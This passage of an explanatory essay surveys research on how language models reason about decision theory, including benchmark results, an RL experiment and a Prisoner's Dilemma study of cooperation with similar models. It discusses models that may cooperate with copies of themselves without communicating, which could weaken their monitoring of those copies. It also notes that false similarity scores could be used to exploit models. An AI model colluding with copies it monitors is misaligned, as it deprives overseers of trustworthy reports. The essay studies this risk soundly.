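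By 2023 Dai had also mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, which studies what philosophical problems are and how people make progress on them. He wrote that year that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was even on the right track, and listed seven difficulties, among them selfish values, commitment races and the mixed population in which CDT agents do better. He recalled that UDT had at first seemed to solve several problems at once, and that nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

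Kosoy replied that all seven difficulties came down to two unfinished parts of her infra-Bayesian research. She agreed that they were still open but thought that progress since UDT's invention had reinforced the idea behind it. She believed that none of the old formal versions was correct, but that the intuition and many of its recommendations were largely justified. Dai wasn't persuaded because, in his experience, a philosophical theory can look very close to a solution and then run into a new set of problems.

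One of Kosoy's two unfinished parts, her theory of agents that locate themselves within the physical world, shows why his caution is reasonable. Applied to people, the theory's monotonicity principle seems to imply that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that only the best-off of a person's copies counts. Kosoy dislikes this conclusion and hopes to change the mathematics or to show that the theory doesn't describe humans. Until someone does either, the theory is a poor basis for an AI that is supposed to care about suffering.

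Research continued on a smaller scale in 2025 and 2026. Demski published his work on trust and Geometric UDT, and others built simple infra-Bayesian agents. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, at Redwood Research, study how AI models reason about decisions, partly with Anthropic. Their work doesn't depend on first finding the right decision theory.

### Testing what models recommend

Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. Some questions test knowledge, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. Others test attitudes by asking what the model would choose when CDT and EDT disagree. Models that knew more about decision theory tended to favour EDT.

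According to Epoch AI, the current version of the test has 407 knowledge questions and 130 attitude questions, nearly all of them original. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of the knowledge questions right. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent, so the knowledge questions can hardly distinguish the best models any longer. The attitude questions have no agreed answers.

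Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reproduces the 2024 finding on newer models and adds that agreement with EDT rises when a model spends longer thinking. Anthropic cares about the result because models that favour EDT may cooperate with their copies without communicating. That could be useful when people want AI systems to work together, but could also make a model less reliable at monitoring a copy of itself. For monitoring, a CDT model might be safer than an updateless one.

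Agreement with EDT on these questions doesn't show that a model follows EDT, because FDT usually gives the same answers. Anthropic looked at 102 responses in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend.

| Mythos 5's conclusion | Responses | Chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT against EDT | 12 | 10 |

This looks like a preference for FDT, although no expert had checked what FDT recommends in each case. One response suggests that the pattern may instead come from remembering published answers. Given the case in which a researcher asks an investor for $100 million, Mythos 5 identified the puzzle, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and concluded that "No" was the expected answer.

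Yudkowsky had already suggested, about Claude Opus 4.7, that the trend towards EDT was really towards something the questions couldn't measure. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the question set's creators examined 17 questions on which that model's answers didn't fully match EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT gave the same answer, so the model departed from FDT as well. Only two questions clearly tested updatelessness, and the creators plan to add more that do.

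Training can also change a model's attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at a time and scored each against the other 15. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages −0.07 points and each defector averages 1.07, so training reinforces defection. Yet if all 16 defect, they get nothing, when they could have averaged 1 point each by all cooperating.

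After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. When asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before. But when asked whether LessWrong recommended irrational behaviour in the same game, it still never answered yes. Someone with a settled view would answer both questions the same way. Companies are unlikely to train models on exactly this game, so the experiment shows that such a shift is possible but doesn't show how large it would be in practice.

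### Cooperating with similar models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions about theories. They told nine models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones, that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma once against another agent. In some prompts, they also gave the model a score for how similar the two agents were. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time.

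| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, which it reaches at a score between 60 and 80 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 per cent when the score is 80 per cent, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at or near zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

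The models' written reasoning suggests that most models that cooperated did so for their own benefit. They seldom mentioned the total welfare of both players, but increasingly argued that similar agents would make the same choice. Some treated the score as the probability of a match. On that reading, if the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for lone defection and 0 for lone cooperation, cooperating becomes worthwhile at a score of 50 per cent if an unmatched opponent always defects, and at 75 per cent if it always does the opposite of what the model does. GPT 5.4 mini tended to argue as a causal decision theorist would, and defected even at a score of 100 per cent.

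So far this resembles decision theory, but Kundu and colleagues then varied where the score came from. In some trials, they told the models it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how an opponent will play. Gemini and Claude responded much as they did to other scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but when it reached 100 per cent they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. An evidential or updateless agent should cooperate only if its choice is connected with the other player's, and a coin toss provides no such connection.

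The models also judged similarity generously. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, different models' answers agreed so little that the models almost always defected when given similarity scores based on agreement. When they read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and cooperated much more. Someone could exploit an AI that cooperates based on similarity by giving it a false score, or by making a hostile agent explain itself in a familiar way.

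These leanings don't amount to holding a decision theory. A model that held one would apply it to the facts the theory treats as relevant, and would give the same answer when only the wording changed. The models in these experiments can explain the theories and often reason correctly from them, but irrelevant details also affect their answers. People are inconsistent about such choices too, and few hold a decision theory in this sense. For safety, it matters more whether a model that monitors its own copies flags their misconduct. Developers could test this by giving the model both ordinary and sabotaged code to review, and varying whether it believes a copy of itself wrote the code.
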